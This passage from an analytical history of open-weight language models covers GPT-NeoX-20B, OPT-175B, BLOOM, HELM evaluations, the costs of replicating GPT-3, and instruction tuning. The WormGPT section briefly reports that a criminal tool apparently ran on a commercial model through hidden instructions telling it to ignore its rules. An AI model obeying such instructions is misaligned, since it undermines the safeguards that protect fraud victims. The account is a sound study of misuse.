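The name "GPT-3" covers several models of different sizes. EleutherAI could not afford to test them with five examples in the prompt, so it used the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues had published. The three smaller versions had scored no more than 26.0%, so GPT-NeoX-20B, at about 33%, easily beat them but still lost to the full model. EleutherAI also believed that the smaller versions had fewer parameters than Hendrycks and colleagues had assumed, with Curie at 6.7 billion instead of 13 billion. That would make them no more than about a third the size of GPT-NeoX-20B.

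GPT-NeoX-20B's MMLU score also depends on how the test is scored. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs for running MMLU. The original program compares only the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D. EleutherAI's program, in the version that Hugging Face tested, compared the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and text together. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 26.2% by the first method and 33.3% by the second. It scored 25.6% on a third program, from Stanford, which required the model to generate the correct letter.

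Weak models find it hard to choose a letter because they have to connect it to an option several lines earlier. Comparing complete answers lets them rely on which one reads most naturally after the question. The same change lowers strong models' scores, and the largest LLaMA dropped from 63.6% to 48.8%. EleutherAI's method therefore narrows the gap between weak and strong models.

The 33.6% that Touvron and colleagues report is so close to 33.3% that it very probably comes from EleutherAI's method, while GPT-3's 43.9% comes from the original one. When both models are scored by the original method, the gap is about 18 points, not ten. GPT-NeoX-20B's lead over the smaller GPT-3 models also disappears, because its 26.2% is practically the same as 26.0% and barely above guessing. The original method may slightly understate what GPT-NeoX-20B had learned, since the model evidently could produce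 some answers that it could not match to letters. But it does not come out ahead of the full GPT-3 in any comparison that uses one method for both models.

Coding scores would also have been useful, since many of GPT-NeoX-20B's design choices were meant to help with code. For instance, its tokenizer had special tokens for runs of spaces and needed 23% fewer tokens than GPT-2's to represent the code in the Pile. Black and colleagues had underestimated the difficulty and cost of the existing coding tests, so they published no coding results.

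### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters

The group had set out to replicate GPT-3, and there are two accounts of why it stopped well short. One is that it ran out of resources. On the same 96 processors at the same speed, a run with GPT-3's training compute would have taken about 14 months, assuming the donor made the hardware available for that long and nothing broke.

In the other account, a member said that many in the group did not want to speed up a race to build more powerful models. This fits Black and colleagues' defense of their release. They argue that companies at the frontier already had better models and would learn little from this one, while safety researchers without such access would learn a lot. The argument would have been weaker for a frontier model, and they add that it depends on the circumstances and that anyone about to release a more powerful model should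 think again.

Both accounts can be true, and it is easier to decide against something you lack the means to do. The shortage of computing is the better-documented reason, and not all members can have shared the reluctance, because some went on to help with BLOOM, which was as large as GPT-3. EleutherAI also says that it later turned from releasing large models to studying them because they had become easier to get.

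Limited computing power does not fully explain GPT-NeoX-20B's weak results. LLaMA-7B, the smallest of Meta's 2023 models, was trained on a trillion tokens using about 4.0 × 10^22 operations, fewer than GPT-NeoX-20B had used. It scored 35.1% on MMLU by the original method, nine points above GPT-NeoX-20B, though its lead was only one point by EleutherAI's method. The donated hardware could have trained a better small model in early 2022 if anyone had known the training method and prepared the data.

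### NovelAI

EleutherAI called its models research artefacts and advised against putting them into products without careful thought. The company Anlatan had already used them in NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories with a language model. NovelAI opened in June 2021, about seven weeks after AI Dungeon's filter angered its players.

NovelAI offered those players the freedom and privacy they had lost. It did not filter fiction, and it encrypted stored stories so that staff could not read them. OpenAI's terms ruled out both practices, but Anlatan had its own copy of the weights and needed nobody's approval.

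The company started with a version of GPT-Neo fine-tuned on fiction, soon added a fine-tuned GPT-J, and later offered versions of FairSeq-13B and GPT-NeoX-20B. It built tools much like AI Dungeon's around the models, including notes that the software inserts into the prompt when a character or place comes up. It also let users train "modules", small sets of additional learned numbers that push the model towards a particular author or genre. Training a module takes little compute because the main weights don't change, but it requires access to the inside of the network, so customers of OpenAI's API had no equivalent.

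Anlatan and CoreWeave also ran GooseAI, a paid service that offered the next model, GPT-NeoX-20B, through an API with fewer rules than OpenAI's. EleutherAI's volunteers delayed the free public download for seven days, until 9 February 2022, as a thank-you to their computing donors. The model was therefore first available to the public through GooseAI.

No controlled comparison shows whether NovelAI's stories were as good as those from AI Dungeon's GPT-3 version, and some subscribers presumably accepted worse prose in exchange for privacy. But people kept paying, which is decent evidence that a fine-tuned model with 6 billion parameters was good enough for this purpose. Errors matter less in fiction, because an invented fact does no damage in a fantasy story and a writer can delete a bad sentence and ask for another.

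Fine-tuning and good tools had let Anlatan sell a product built on a weak base, but the company still wanted a stronger model. In 2023 it began training its own models from scratch, and in 2024 it released a 70-billion-parameter model built on Meta's Llama 3.

### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, published a version of GPT-J that he had fine-tuned on posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, which is notorious for racism and other abuse. No commercial provider would have hosted such a model. The dataset, which academics had collected for research on online extremism, contained more than 130 million posts from a period of about three and a half years.

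The model wrote like the board's users, including their slurs and conspiracy theories, and could stay on a thread's topic. Kilcher connected it to a program that posted its output on /pol/ without disclosing that a machine had written it. By his account, the program made about 15,000 posts in a day, and he then ran several more copies, for a total of around 30,000. Some users grew suspicious of a poster who was active at all hours, sometimes sent empty replies, and posted under the flag of the Seychelles, where the connection appeared to come from. Others argued that no bot could write so naturally. Once users suspected one bot, they began to accuse each other of being bots.

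Kilcher put the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. People downloaded them more than a thousand times before the company restricted and then blocked access. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised Kilcher's 4chan experiment. Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University organised a public statement condemning the deployment, and several hundred researchers signed it. Their main complaint was that Kilcher had exposed people to abusive text without their consent and with no research purpose that could justify it. Kilcher called the experiment a prank and replied that the board was already full of such text and that nobody had shown any actual harm.

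Kilcher's project shows that a determined person needed few resources and no company's backing. The base model and the data were free, and the fine-tuning was a small job compared with GPT-J's original training. Removing the files from one website did not remove the copies people had already made.

Kilcher pointed to the surprising result that GPT-4chan scored higher than both GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods. Many people give the same wrong answers to the test's questions, so a model that has learned to contradict popular opinion can score higher without having learned more facts from the forum.

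### WormGPT

WormGPT had a more plainly criminal purpose. In July 2023 the security company SlashNext reported that someone was advertising it on a hacking forum as an unrestricted alternative to ChatGPT. The seller, who charged a monthly fee, said it was based on GPT-J and trained on material about malware.

The evidence for these claims was thin. SlashNext tried the tool on one main task, an email pressing an employee to pay a false invoice, and found the result persuasive. GPT-J could easily write such an email after some fine-tuning, because these messages are short, follow a familiar pattern and contain few facts. There was much less evidence that the tool could write effective malware. No outsider published the weights or the training data, so even the link to GPT-J rests mainly on the seller's word. At least one buyer complained that the product was not worth the money. The seller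 closed the service in August 2023, after journalists had identified him.

Sellers kept using the WormGPT name after the original product ended. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined newer tools sold under that name and found that one ran on Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and another on Mixtral, a downloadable model from the French company Mistral. Neither used GPT-J. The Grok version apparently used xAI's ordinary API, with hidden instructions for the model to ignore its rules.

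This suggests that criminals may not depend on open weights. A provider's ban works only as well as it is enforced, and a customer who can get around the rules on a strong rented model may have no use for a weak free one. The advantage of GPT-J for such a seller was that he could use it without an account that the model's owner could close.

### Where weak weights were enough

In all three cases, fine-tuning gave GPT-J or its relatives a narrow style, and people supplied most of the content. NovelAI's subscribers provided the plot, /pol/ users wrote the threads the bot replied to, and a fraudster would provide the company name and the invoice amount. The model had to continue the text plausibly but didn't have to be correct. Plausible continuation was the ability that came closest to GPT-3's in EleutherAI's tests.

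OpenAI would also have prohibited all of them. Some people therefore chose the weaker model because of its terms, and would have done so even if the gap in quality had been larger. WormGPT supports this reading, because its seller advertised GPT-J even though copies of the much stronger LLaMA had already been circulating for four months.

Because both the models and the Pile were public, researchers could measure how much training text a model repeats word for word. They could also trace where GPT-J stores a particular fact and change it. EleutherAI published snapshots of GPT-NeoX-20B from every 1,000 steps of training so that others could study how abilities develop. Meta used GPT-J to build Toolformer, which learned to call outside tools, and in 2023 developers turned GPT-J into the chatbots Dolly and GPT4All-J.

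These examples are not a fair sample of what people attempted, because scandals were more likely to be reported than, say, a firm that tried GPT-J for customer support and gave up. The examples therefore probably make weak open models look more harmful than they were in typical use, and they leave out many of the failures. The test results show more clearly what the models lacked. A model that scores close to chance on MMLU when it has to pick a letter, and becomes unreliable at addition beyond three digits, cannot reliably answer a customer's question or check a calculation. Fine-tuning it on polite or expert-sounding text would have made its wrong answers sound better. EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter model did not show whether a downloadable model of GPT-3's full size would do any better.

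## OPT-175B, BLOOM and GLM-130B: models of about GPT-3's size

Between May and August 2022, three groups released the weights of models roughly as large as GPT-3: OPT-175B from Meta, BLOOM from the research collaboration BigScience, and GLM-130B from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI. Meta and BigScience also used at least as much training compute as OpenAI had. But GPT-3's usefulness did not come from size and compute alone, so these models could not simply replace it, even for people with the machines to run them.

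### OPT-175B

Meta wanted a copy of GPT-3 whose internals researchers could examine. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, whose design and settings largely follow OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. Meta trained the largest on 992 Nvidia A100 processors, about ten times as many as EleutherAI had for GPT-NeoX-20B.

The training text was about 180 billion tokens, nearly all of it English. It combined news, books and stories with parts of the Pile and long comment threads from Reddit. The team left out some parts of the Pile because they had made small trial models unstable, and the parts it kept included no collections of program code. The model was trained on 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 had been, so it went through its text about 1.7 times on average.

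With the same number of parameters and tokens as GPT-3, OPT-175B needed the same 3.15 × 10^23 operations. Each processor reached up to 147 trillion operations a second, which gives a minimum training time of

3.15 × 10^23 / (992 × 147 trillion) ≈ 2.2 million seconds, or 25 days

The run actually took about two months, partly because the hardware kept failing. Engineers restarted it by hand at least 35 times, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that it restarted automatically more than 70 times. At each manual restart, the engineers tested the servers, removed the suspect ones and resumed from the last saved copy of the model. They replaced more than 100 servers in all.

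The training was also unstable. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the text, should fall as training continues, but OPT's sometimes shot up and did not come back down. The engineers rescued the run by returning to an earlier saved copy and continuing with a lower learning rate. They did this several times, and also put a tighter limit on how far a single step could move the weights. They tried a different training algorithm too, but it soon stopped making progress. Repeating the run without each change would have cost too much, so nobody knows how these repairs affected the finished model.

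Meta published its training software, a logbook of the run and the OPT models with up to 66 billion parameters. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories could apply for the weights of OPT-175B. The licence prohibited commercial use, so a company like Latitude could not have replaced GPT-3 with OPT-175B. Zhang and colleagues also considered the technology premature for commercial products.

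### BLOOM and GLM-130B

BLOOM began with a public grant of computing time on Jean Zay, a supercomputer funded by the French government. The company Hugging Face and a group of French researchers in natural language processing started the project, and more than 1,200 people registered to take part. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) point out in *BLOOM* that EleutherAI had until then been the only non-corporate developer of large language models outside China.

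BigScience wanted a model that did not learn mainly from English, so it collected 1.61 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. It began with eight of the most widely spoken languages and let any group of three or more fluent speakers add another if they agreed to choose its sources and guide how its text was processed. English still made up 30% of the text and program code 11%, while Swahili, with 236 megabytes, made up about 0.015%.

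Even this small amount of Swahili was useful. In a translation test from Swahili into English, BLOOM scored 37.4 points, compared with 30.4 for M2M-100, a much smaller model built for translation. From English into Yoruba it scored only 2.6, though M2M-100 did no better. BLOOM also wrote better summaries than OPT in a test covering nine languages. The other languages left less room for English in BLOOM's training data, which by a rough count included about 110 billion English tokens, well under half as many as GPT-3's.

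The training took about three and a half months on 384 A100 processors. BigScience had planned to use its 341 billion tokens once. But during the project DeepMind's researchers published their finding that large models needed more text, and the team added another 25 billion tokens by repeating some of it. The total compute was

6 × 176 billion × 366 billion ≈ 3.9 × 10^23 operations

or about 23% more than GPT-3's. BLOOM still saw only about two tokens per parameter, a tenth of the ratio that DeepMind recommended.

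BLOOM's training went much more smoothly than OPT's. One or two processors failed each week, but spare servers took over automatically, and the loss spiked only once and recovered quickly. BigScience had learned from an earlier trial with 104 billion parameters, which had become unstable and could not be recovered. It suspected that the cause was the trial's number format, which could not represent very large values, so it switched to one with a wider range. It also kept an extra normalising step for stability, although its own experiments had found that the step made models worse at tasks when the prompt included no examples. Le Scao and colleagues acknowledge that the new number format may have made the step unnecessary.

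Anyone could download BLOOM for free, under a licence with 13 restrictions aimed at harmful uses. The licence did not prohibit commercial use, so a company like Eteria could sell access to the model in competition with OpenAI.

GLM-130B was trained on both Chinese and English text. A researcher at Rethink Priorities thought it was probably better than GPT-3, but did not claim this for OPT-175B or BLOOM. It was the smallest of the three models. At two bytes per parameter, it takes 260 GB of memory, while each of the others takes about 350 GB.

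### Did OPT match GPT-3?

Zhang and colleagues describe OPT-175B as comparable to GPT-3. They compared the two on 16 standard language tests, mostly using the GPT-3 scores OpenAI had published in 2020. Without examples in the prompt, OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tests and did worse on three. Results on the other three were erratic for both families of models, probably because these tests were small, one having only 56 questions.

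People mainly used GPT-3 with few-shot prompting, so results with examples in the prompt matter more. Zhang and colleagues describe the two families' average performance on these as similar in their text, but in the caption to the graph of the same results they describe OPT as lagging behind.

OPT was better than Davinci, the API version of GPT-3, at detecting racist or sexist statements in all four set-ups that Meta tried. Meta thinks the Reddit comments in OPT's training data helped with this. The comments probably also explain why OPT produced more abusive text than Davinci. On one conversation test, OPT did about as well as BlenderBot 1, which Meta had trained specifically as a chatbot.

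Rethink Priorities calculated that OPT's accuracy was about 2% lower than GPT-3's on average across 14 of the tests. Its researcher counted OPT as a successful copy because the gap was just within his threshold, which he called somewhat arbitrary. But people who had used the models, or talked to those who had, reported that OPT was much worse than GPT-3 in practice, and one had heard complaints that it was even worse than GPT-NeoX-20B. The same person added that the comparison with GPT-3 might be unfair to OPT, because the GPT-3 that customers used in 2022 was very different from the 2020 model.

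The researcher replied that Meta's main tests had used the original 2020 scores, so OpenAI's later improvements could not have affected them. But he conceded that he would probably no longer call OPT a successful copy. In January 2023 he wrote in a note added to the study that both OPT-175B and BLOOM were very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall.

Part of the disagreement comes from the tests, most of which ask a model to choose between a few given answers, while users want it to write something. Zhang and colleagues themselves found that OPT often got stuck repeating itself, and that when given a direct instruction, it tended to write a conversation beginning with the instruction instead of carrying it out. This is normal for a base model, but by 2022 OpenAI's customers were using models tuned to follow instructions, so anyone who tried both would easily have noticed the difference.

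The correction also affects the 23 months that Rethink Priorities counted between GPT-3 and an equally good model with obtainable weights. If OPT was not as good as GPT-3, the wait was longer, at about 26 months if GLM-130B was the first to match it, or about 33 if LLaMA was.

### HELM

Developers had mostly tested their own models, each in their own way. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, or HELM, chose 16 main tests and found published results for the average model on only 17.9% of them. According to Stanford CRFM's announcement of the project, *Language Models are Changing AI* (2022), several commercial models had essentially no public results.

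The Stanford team gave 30 models from 12 organisations the same prompts, usually with five worked examples. Ten of the models were open, 17 were available only through an API, and three were private. The main tests covered tasks such as answering questions, summarising articles, ranking search results and detecting abusive comments. Besides accuracy, the team measured qualities such as bias and how well a model handled typing errors. It also ran 26 further tests of particular skills and risks. The API fees came to $38,001, and running the open models took about 19,500 processor-hours.

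To rank the models, the team compared every pair on every main test and counted how often each model was more accurate. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, won more than 90% of the time. A private model from Microsoft and Nvidia with 530 billion parameters came second, and a private instruction-tuned model from Anthropic with 52 billion came third.

OPT-175B was the most accurate open model overall. It, GLM-130B, BLOOM and the original GPT-3 were among ten models that won clearly more than half of their comparisons. BLOOM ranked in the bottom two of this group, below the original GPT-3. GLM-130B was somewhat less accurate than OPT-175B but more robust to typing errors and similar changes to the text.

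The gap between OPT and text-davinci-002 varied widely with the task. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a text, OPT scored 79.1% and text-davinci-002 81.5%. On made-up reasoning problems in ordinary English, OPT scored 29.4% and text-davinci-002 65.1%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, text-davinci-002 solved 35.0%, and no other model trained mainly on text solved more than 16%.

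OPT came second among these text models on the made-up reasoning problems, ahead of the original GPT-3. This supports the critic's suspicion that users were comparing OPT with a better product than the 2020 model Meta had copied, and by 2022 even an accurate copy of that model was no longer good enough.

Liang and colleagues found that the best restricted model beat the best open one on all 16 main tests, in most cases by no more than five points. The gap was larger on both search tests and on three tests that depend heavily on knowledge, including MMLU. GPT-NeoX-20B had similarly come much closer to GPT-3 at finishing passages than at recalling facts. Liang and colleagues thought OPT, BLOOM and GLM-130B had greatly narrowed the gap within a year. But they could not test some of the strongest private models, such as Google's PaLM, so the gap was probably larger than they measured.

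It is hard to tell how much of this gap came from the base models. Instruction tuning probably explains a good deal of it, because Anthropic's tuned model beat OPT with less than a third as many parameters. The second-placed model was not instruction-tuned but was three times OPT's size. OpenAI had published very little about how it made text-davinci-002, which may have had a better base as well as better tuning. HELM therefore does not show how well OPT would have done with the same later training.

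The format of the questions mattered as much here as it had for GPT-NeoX-20B on MMLU. On OpenBookQA, a science quiz, OPT scored 58.6% and Anthropic's model 55.8% when the testers scored each possible answer separately. When they listed the answers and asked for a letter, OPT fell to 30.9% and Anthropic's model rose to 69.6%. The change took OPT from slightly ahead to almost 40 points behind, and many readers of a results table would never notice which format was used. A new prompt format also cut BLOOM's accuracy on one question-answering test from around 60% to 8.5%.

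A product developer could work around some of this by finding the format that suited the model. But chatbot users write their requests however they like, so a model that is accurate in only one format will often answer them incorrectly.

### Possible causes of the shortfall

OPT and BLOOM were the size of GPT-3 and used at least as much training compute, so any weakness in the base models must have another cause. The blog post *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?* (2023) compares the published methods, focusing on the training text and the repairs made during training.

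| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B | BLOOM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 175 billion | 175 billion | 176 billion |
| Tokens in the training text | 500 billion | 180 billion | 341 billion |
| Tokens read during training | 300 billion | 300 billion | 366 billion |
| Training compute (operations) | 3.15 × 10^23 | 3.15 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^23 |

OpenAI had more text than it needed, so it could draw more heavily on the best sources. It also trained a program to remove low-quality web pages, which Meta and BigScience did not do. Meta had to train on much of its text more than once, and some duplicates probably remained after it had removed many. The post also argues that BLOOM's text contained too many academic datasets and too little of the web's variety.

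The suspected faults in training include OPT's changes of learning rate and its number format, which had the same narrow range as the one BigScience abandoned. For BLOOM, the main suspected fault is the extra normalising step. This explanation has the best support, because BigScience had tested the step on smaller models and measured the harm. The others are plausible guesses. Testing them properly would have meant training a model of this size again, using about 1,000 A100 processors for two months.

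### What it cost to copy GPT-3

Rethink Priorities' case studies cover nine models, including GPT-3. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI introduced GPT-3. It did not release the weights. Other companies built models of this class in 2021 and 2022, so several organisations could build one long before outsiders could download one.

Copying also became much cheaper. The table gives Rethink Priorities' best estimates, which are quite uncertain.

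| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including trials and failed runs | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Better hardware accounts for much of the fall. The A100 processors that Meta used could be up to six times as efficient as the generation OpenAI had used. Meta also benefited from published research and free software. Both OPT and BLOOM used Nvidia's Megatron-LM, a program that divides a large model among many processors.

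Even at the lower price, computing was a bigger obstacle than expertise. Rethink Priorities estimates that computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries in an average project of this kind. More of either could partly make up for a shortage of the other. Only the top three to seven laboratories had the skills and equipment to succeed with about $2 million for computing. Four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have managed with about $10 million, because they could afford mistakes and less efficient training.

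Rethink Priorities judges that publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up the copying most, followed by donated computing, as with EleutherAI and BigScience, and then free training software. This ranking is one researcher's judgement from a small number of cases. But publicity plausibly mattered a great deal, since a company has little reason to spend millions of dollars on a copy until it knows the original is useful.

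The study may underestimate the difficulty of selecting good training text. Its researcher did not consider training text a serious obstacle, because collecting the raw material for GPT-3's dataset would have cost only about $660,000. That view is reasonable if OPT was as good as GPT-3. But if OPT fell short because of its training text, the difficult part was knowing what to keep, and OpenAI had not published enough detail for others to repeat its selection.

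### Running a model of this size

BLOOM's weights were free, but using them required equipment that very few people owned. The weights take up 352 GB, so holding them requires at least five GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, and processing text requires more memory. BigScience ran a public BLOOM service on 16 GPUs.

A user could keep the weights on a disk and load them in pieces, but the computer needs all of them for every token it writes. A disk that reads 3 GB a second would take about two minutes to supply them once, so a single sentence could take an hour. Even good hardware could be too slow for most online products. *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?* gives the example of 16 processors with 40 GB each, which took ten seconds to answer a single request without expert optimisation.

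Fine-tuning was harder still, since the usual method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. For BLOOM this comes to 2.8 terabytes, which requires at least 36 of the largest processors. Le Scao and colleagues note that people usually adapted models of this size with prompts instead. Most people who downloaded BLOOM therefore could not fine-tune it as NovelAI had fine-tuned GPT-J, and used it much as they would have used a rented model.

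Rethink Priorities estimated that BLOOM could produce 150 million words a day for $240, assuming the machine was always in use. That is more than 1,700 words a second, which is possible only if the machine works on many texts at once. A developer with few users would have paid nearly as much for a mostly idle machine. At OpenAI's late-2022 price, $240 bought about 9 million words from GPT-3, so anyone who needed fewer words a day would have paid less for the API, which also gave better results.

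Even a fairly busy product would have gained little by switching to BLOOM. The average GPT-3 application of early 2021 produced about 15 million words a day, which would have cost $400 at the later price. BLOOM would have saved $160 a day, or about $58,000 a year, but an engineer to keep the system running would have cost much or all of that.

The costs were different for an organisation with a large job and its own specialists. Rethink Priorities estimates that using BLOOM to generate as much text as 1% of a year's tweets would cost about $160,000 in computing and $250,000 in salaries. It also thinks that hundreds to thousands of people had the skills and resources to run such a model independently. That was enough people for research and a few hosting companies, but far fewer than the tens of thousands of developers already using OpenAI's API.

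Two developments in 2022 made these models easier to run. The first was a reliable way to store each weight in 8 bits, or one byte, which halves BLOOM's memory to about 176 GB. Simple rounding works poorly because one byte can represent only 256 values. In models with more than about 6.7 billion parameters, a few of the numbers passing through the network become far larger than the rest. If the 256 values are spread widely enough to cover them, most of the smaller numbers round to nearly the same value. The new method handled the few large numbers separately at higher precision and lost almost no accuracy. BLOOM could then fit on three 80 GB processors, or barely on eight gaming cards with 24 GB each. A university laboratory might have had such a machine, but hardly any hobbyists did.

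The second was Petals, a network that let volunteers run BLOOM together. BLOOM has 70 layers, which run in order. Each volunteer's computer held a few layers, ran them and passed the result to the next computer. At one byte per parameter a layer takes about 2.5 GB, so a card with 12 GB could hold four layers, and 18 such cards could hold the whole model. Users got about one token a second, enough for a slow conversation. They could also train small additions to the model, much like NovelAI's modules.

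Petals let people with ordinary gaming computers use a model of GPT-3's size, but without some of the independence that usually comes with having the weights. The service worked only while enough volunteers stayed connected, and strangers' computers processed whatever a user wrote. A hospital with confidential records, or a player who had left AI Dungeon because staff could read private stories, would have had good reason to avoid it.

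## Instruction tuning, step-by-step prompting and tools before LLaMA

Few people could run BLOOM or OPT-175B, and even fewer could fine-tune them, so most trailing actors had to get more out of smaller models. Researchers tried three main methods: instruction tuning on large collections of tasks; step-by-step prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers; and tool use, in which it passes part of a problem to another program, such as a calculator. The gains varied greatly with the task and the base model, and step-by-step prompting made most small models worse at arithmetic.

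### T0

BigScience, the collaboration that built BLOOM, released an instruction-tuned model called T0 in October 2021. It started from the 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5.

Researchers had already published hundreds of datasets for training and testing language software, each in its own format. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021) describes how BigScience used templates to turn them into requests. One dataset contains pairs of questions from the website Quora, labeled by whether they mean the same thing. One template for it is a plain question about whether the two are duplicates. Another is written from the point of view of a Quora administrator who wants to know whether to merge them. Thirty-six contributors from 24 institutions wrote templates, and the collection grew to 2,073 templates for 177 datasets.

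Tuning adjusted the model's weights to make the correct answer to each filled-in template more probable. BigScience kept four kinds of task out of the training, including judging whether one sentence implies another, to test whether the model could do kinds of task it hadn't been trained on. With no examples in the prompt, T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on nine of 11 datasets for these tasks, with a sixteenth as many parameters. T5 did much worse on the same prompts before the tuning, so the improvement came from the tuning.

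The comparison left out GPT-3's main strength, learning from examples in the prompt. But it favoured GPT-3 in another way, because T0's score was its median over many prompt wordings, while GPT-3's came from a single one. Webson and colleagues tried ten wordings of one test on GPT-3, and nine produced results close to guessing. Someone who simply typed a request might therefore have got more from T0 than from the much larger GPT-3.

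Instruction tuning did not help every small model. Google researchers found that it made an 8-billion-parameter version of FLAN worse at unfamiliar tasks, while T0, trained in much the same way, improved even at 3 billion parameters. Webson and colleagues suggest that T0 did better because its templates were more varied and because T5, the model it was built on, had first learned by filling gaps in passages, which seems to prepare a model better for fine-tuning than predicting the next token does.

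### Tuned and untuned models on MMLU

By late 2022 developers were tuning models on many more tasks. Google's Flan-T5 (October 2022) also started from T5 and used 1,836 tasks, some of which included written-out reasoning. The catalogue *Transformer models* (2023) lists Flan-T5 in five sizes, from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) describe in *OPT-IML* how Meta tuned its OPT models on 1,991 tasks from eight collections.

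The table gives MMLU scores, in percent, with five examples in the prompt. PaLM was a private Google model.

| Base model | Before tuning | After tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 25.9 | 29.5 |
| OPT, 30 billion | 26.1 | 43.2 |
| OPT, 175 billion | 34.2 | 47.1 |
| T5, 11 billion (tuned: Flan-T5-XXL) | 25.9 | 55.1 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 55.1 | 59.6 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 71.3 | 73.5 |

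Most of these scores come from Iyer and colleagues. The score for Flan-T5-XXL, the largest Flan-T5 model, comes from Touvron and colleagues and is 0.2 points higher than Iyer and colleagues' figure.

Flan-T5 is the strongest evidence that open models did not lag everywhere before LLaMA. Its largest version takes up 22 GB at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on one data-centre processor. On MMLU, it beat the original GPT-3 by 11 points using the 43.9% GPT-3 score that Hendrycks and colleagues measured, and by more using the 32.3% that Iyer and colleagues list. It also beat GPT-3 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning and language tasks, by 45.3% to 33.6%, and on RAFT, a text classification test, by 79.5% to 64.5%.

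Flan-T5 had overtaken the model that open developers had been trying to copy, but on MMLU it still trailed text-davinci-002, the tuned GPT-3 that OpenAI was selling by then. Text-davinci-002 scored 64.5%, more than nine points above Flan-T5. It was also slightly ahead on BIG-Bench Hard, though behind on RAFT.

Tuning helped models of middling ability most. It added 17 points to OPT-30B and 13 to OPT-175B, but fewer than four to the smallest OPT and only two to five to PaLM. A likely explanation is that the smallest OPT had learned too little for tuning to help much, while PaLM could already apply what it had learned when given five examples.

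Other results from Meta's tests fit this explanation. On 14 standard language tests, tuning raised OPT-175B's average from 61.4% to 68.2% when the prompt contained no examples. With up to 32 examples, the average rose only from 69.9% to 70.3%. Instruction tuning had much the same effect as a good few-shot prompt. This helped users, who rarely write 32 examples, but it is a smaller achievement than giving a model new abilities.

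The same tests also show how easily a comparison can favour a small tuned model. Without examples in the prompt, the tuned OPT-30B beat the untuned OPT-175B by about five points, but with examples it lost by more than five. On another set of tests, which averaged scores over many prompt wordings, the tuned model won by 20 points without examples and by 12 with five examples. The first set used prompts that researchers had already refined for models like GPT-3, so the untuned model could follow them more easily.

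### How weak was T5?

T5 was probably a much better base model than its score of 25.9% suggests, so Flan-T5's gain of 29 points does not prove that tuning with little compute can make up for a weak base. T5 was pre-trained on a trillion tokens, more than three times as many as OPT-175B. It was also trained to fill gaps in text instead of continuing it, so few-shot prompts were an unfamiliar format and could reveal little of what it had learned.

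UnifiedQA, the T5 model fine-tuned on question-answering datasets that mostly resembled the test, supports this. It had scored 48.9% in 2020, so about 23 of the 29 points were available two years before Flan-T5. One of its training datasets was a set of English reading exams for schoolchildren in China.

Researchers disagreed about how to classify this kind of preparation. *The Flan Collection* (2023), which describes the tuning data, counts MMLU as a held-out test, meaning that its questions were not part of the tuning. Iyer and colleagues call it "partially supervised" because their models had been tuned on other tasks in the same broad category. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a model that has never seen the test questions is still better prepared for them if it has been tuned on many similar ones. The gains on BIG-Bench Hard and RAFT suggest that Flan-T5 had learned more than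 how to answer exam questions, but those tests also mostly require short answers with a single correct form.

### BLOOMZ and the cost of short answers

BigScience applied the same method to BLOOM and to mT5, a multilingual relative of T5, to produce BLOOMZ and mT0. In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues (2022) report that tuning BLOOM only on English tasks also made it better at following requests in other languages it had seen in pre-training. Developers could therefore improve a model for speakers of a language with few labelled datasets.

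The largest mT0, with 13 billion parameters, also beat the 176-billion-parameter BLOOMZ on tasks that neither had been trained on. Sutawika and colleagues credit mT5's design and its longer pre-training, on a trillion tokens compared with BLOOM's 366 billion. This is further evidence that the results of instruction tuning depend on the base model, though a model need not be large to be a good base.

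However, the tuning hurt BLOOMZ's writing. The tuning data consisted mostly of single-sentence answers, so BLOOMZ learned to give short ones. Its translation and summarising scores rose early in the tuning and then fell, while its comprehension scores kept rising. On HumanEval, its solutions were 70% shorter than BLOOM's, and it solved 12.1% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with BLOOM's 15.5%. A version tuned without code solved 6.1%. The mT0 models, whose base had not been trained on code, solved none.

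Part of the problem was that BLOOMZ stopped too soon. When the researchers prevented it from ending its answer before a minimum length, its score on one translation task rose by nine points. The lack of training on long answers was harder to fix in software. T0's training, for instance, cut off every answer at 256 tokens, less than a page.

Flan-T5 probably had the same weaknesses, though the evidence about its own writing is indirect. Its tuning tasks were mostly of the same kind, it shares mT0's basic design, and neither model's base was trained for programming. A business could have used Flan-T5 to sort complaints or pull a date out of a contract, but it would have been a poor choice for drafting a long letter or writing software, which were among the most popular uses of the models OpenAI rented out.

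### Step-by-step prompting

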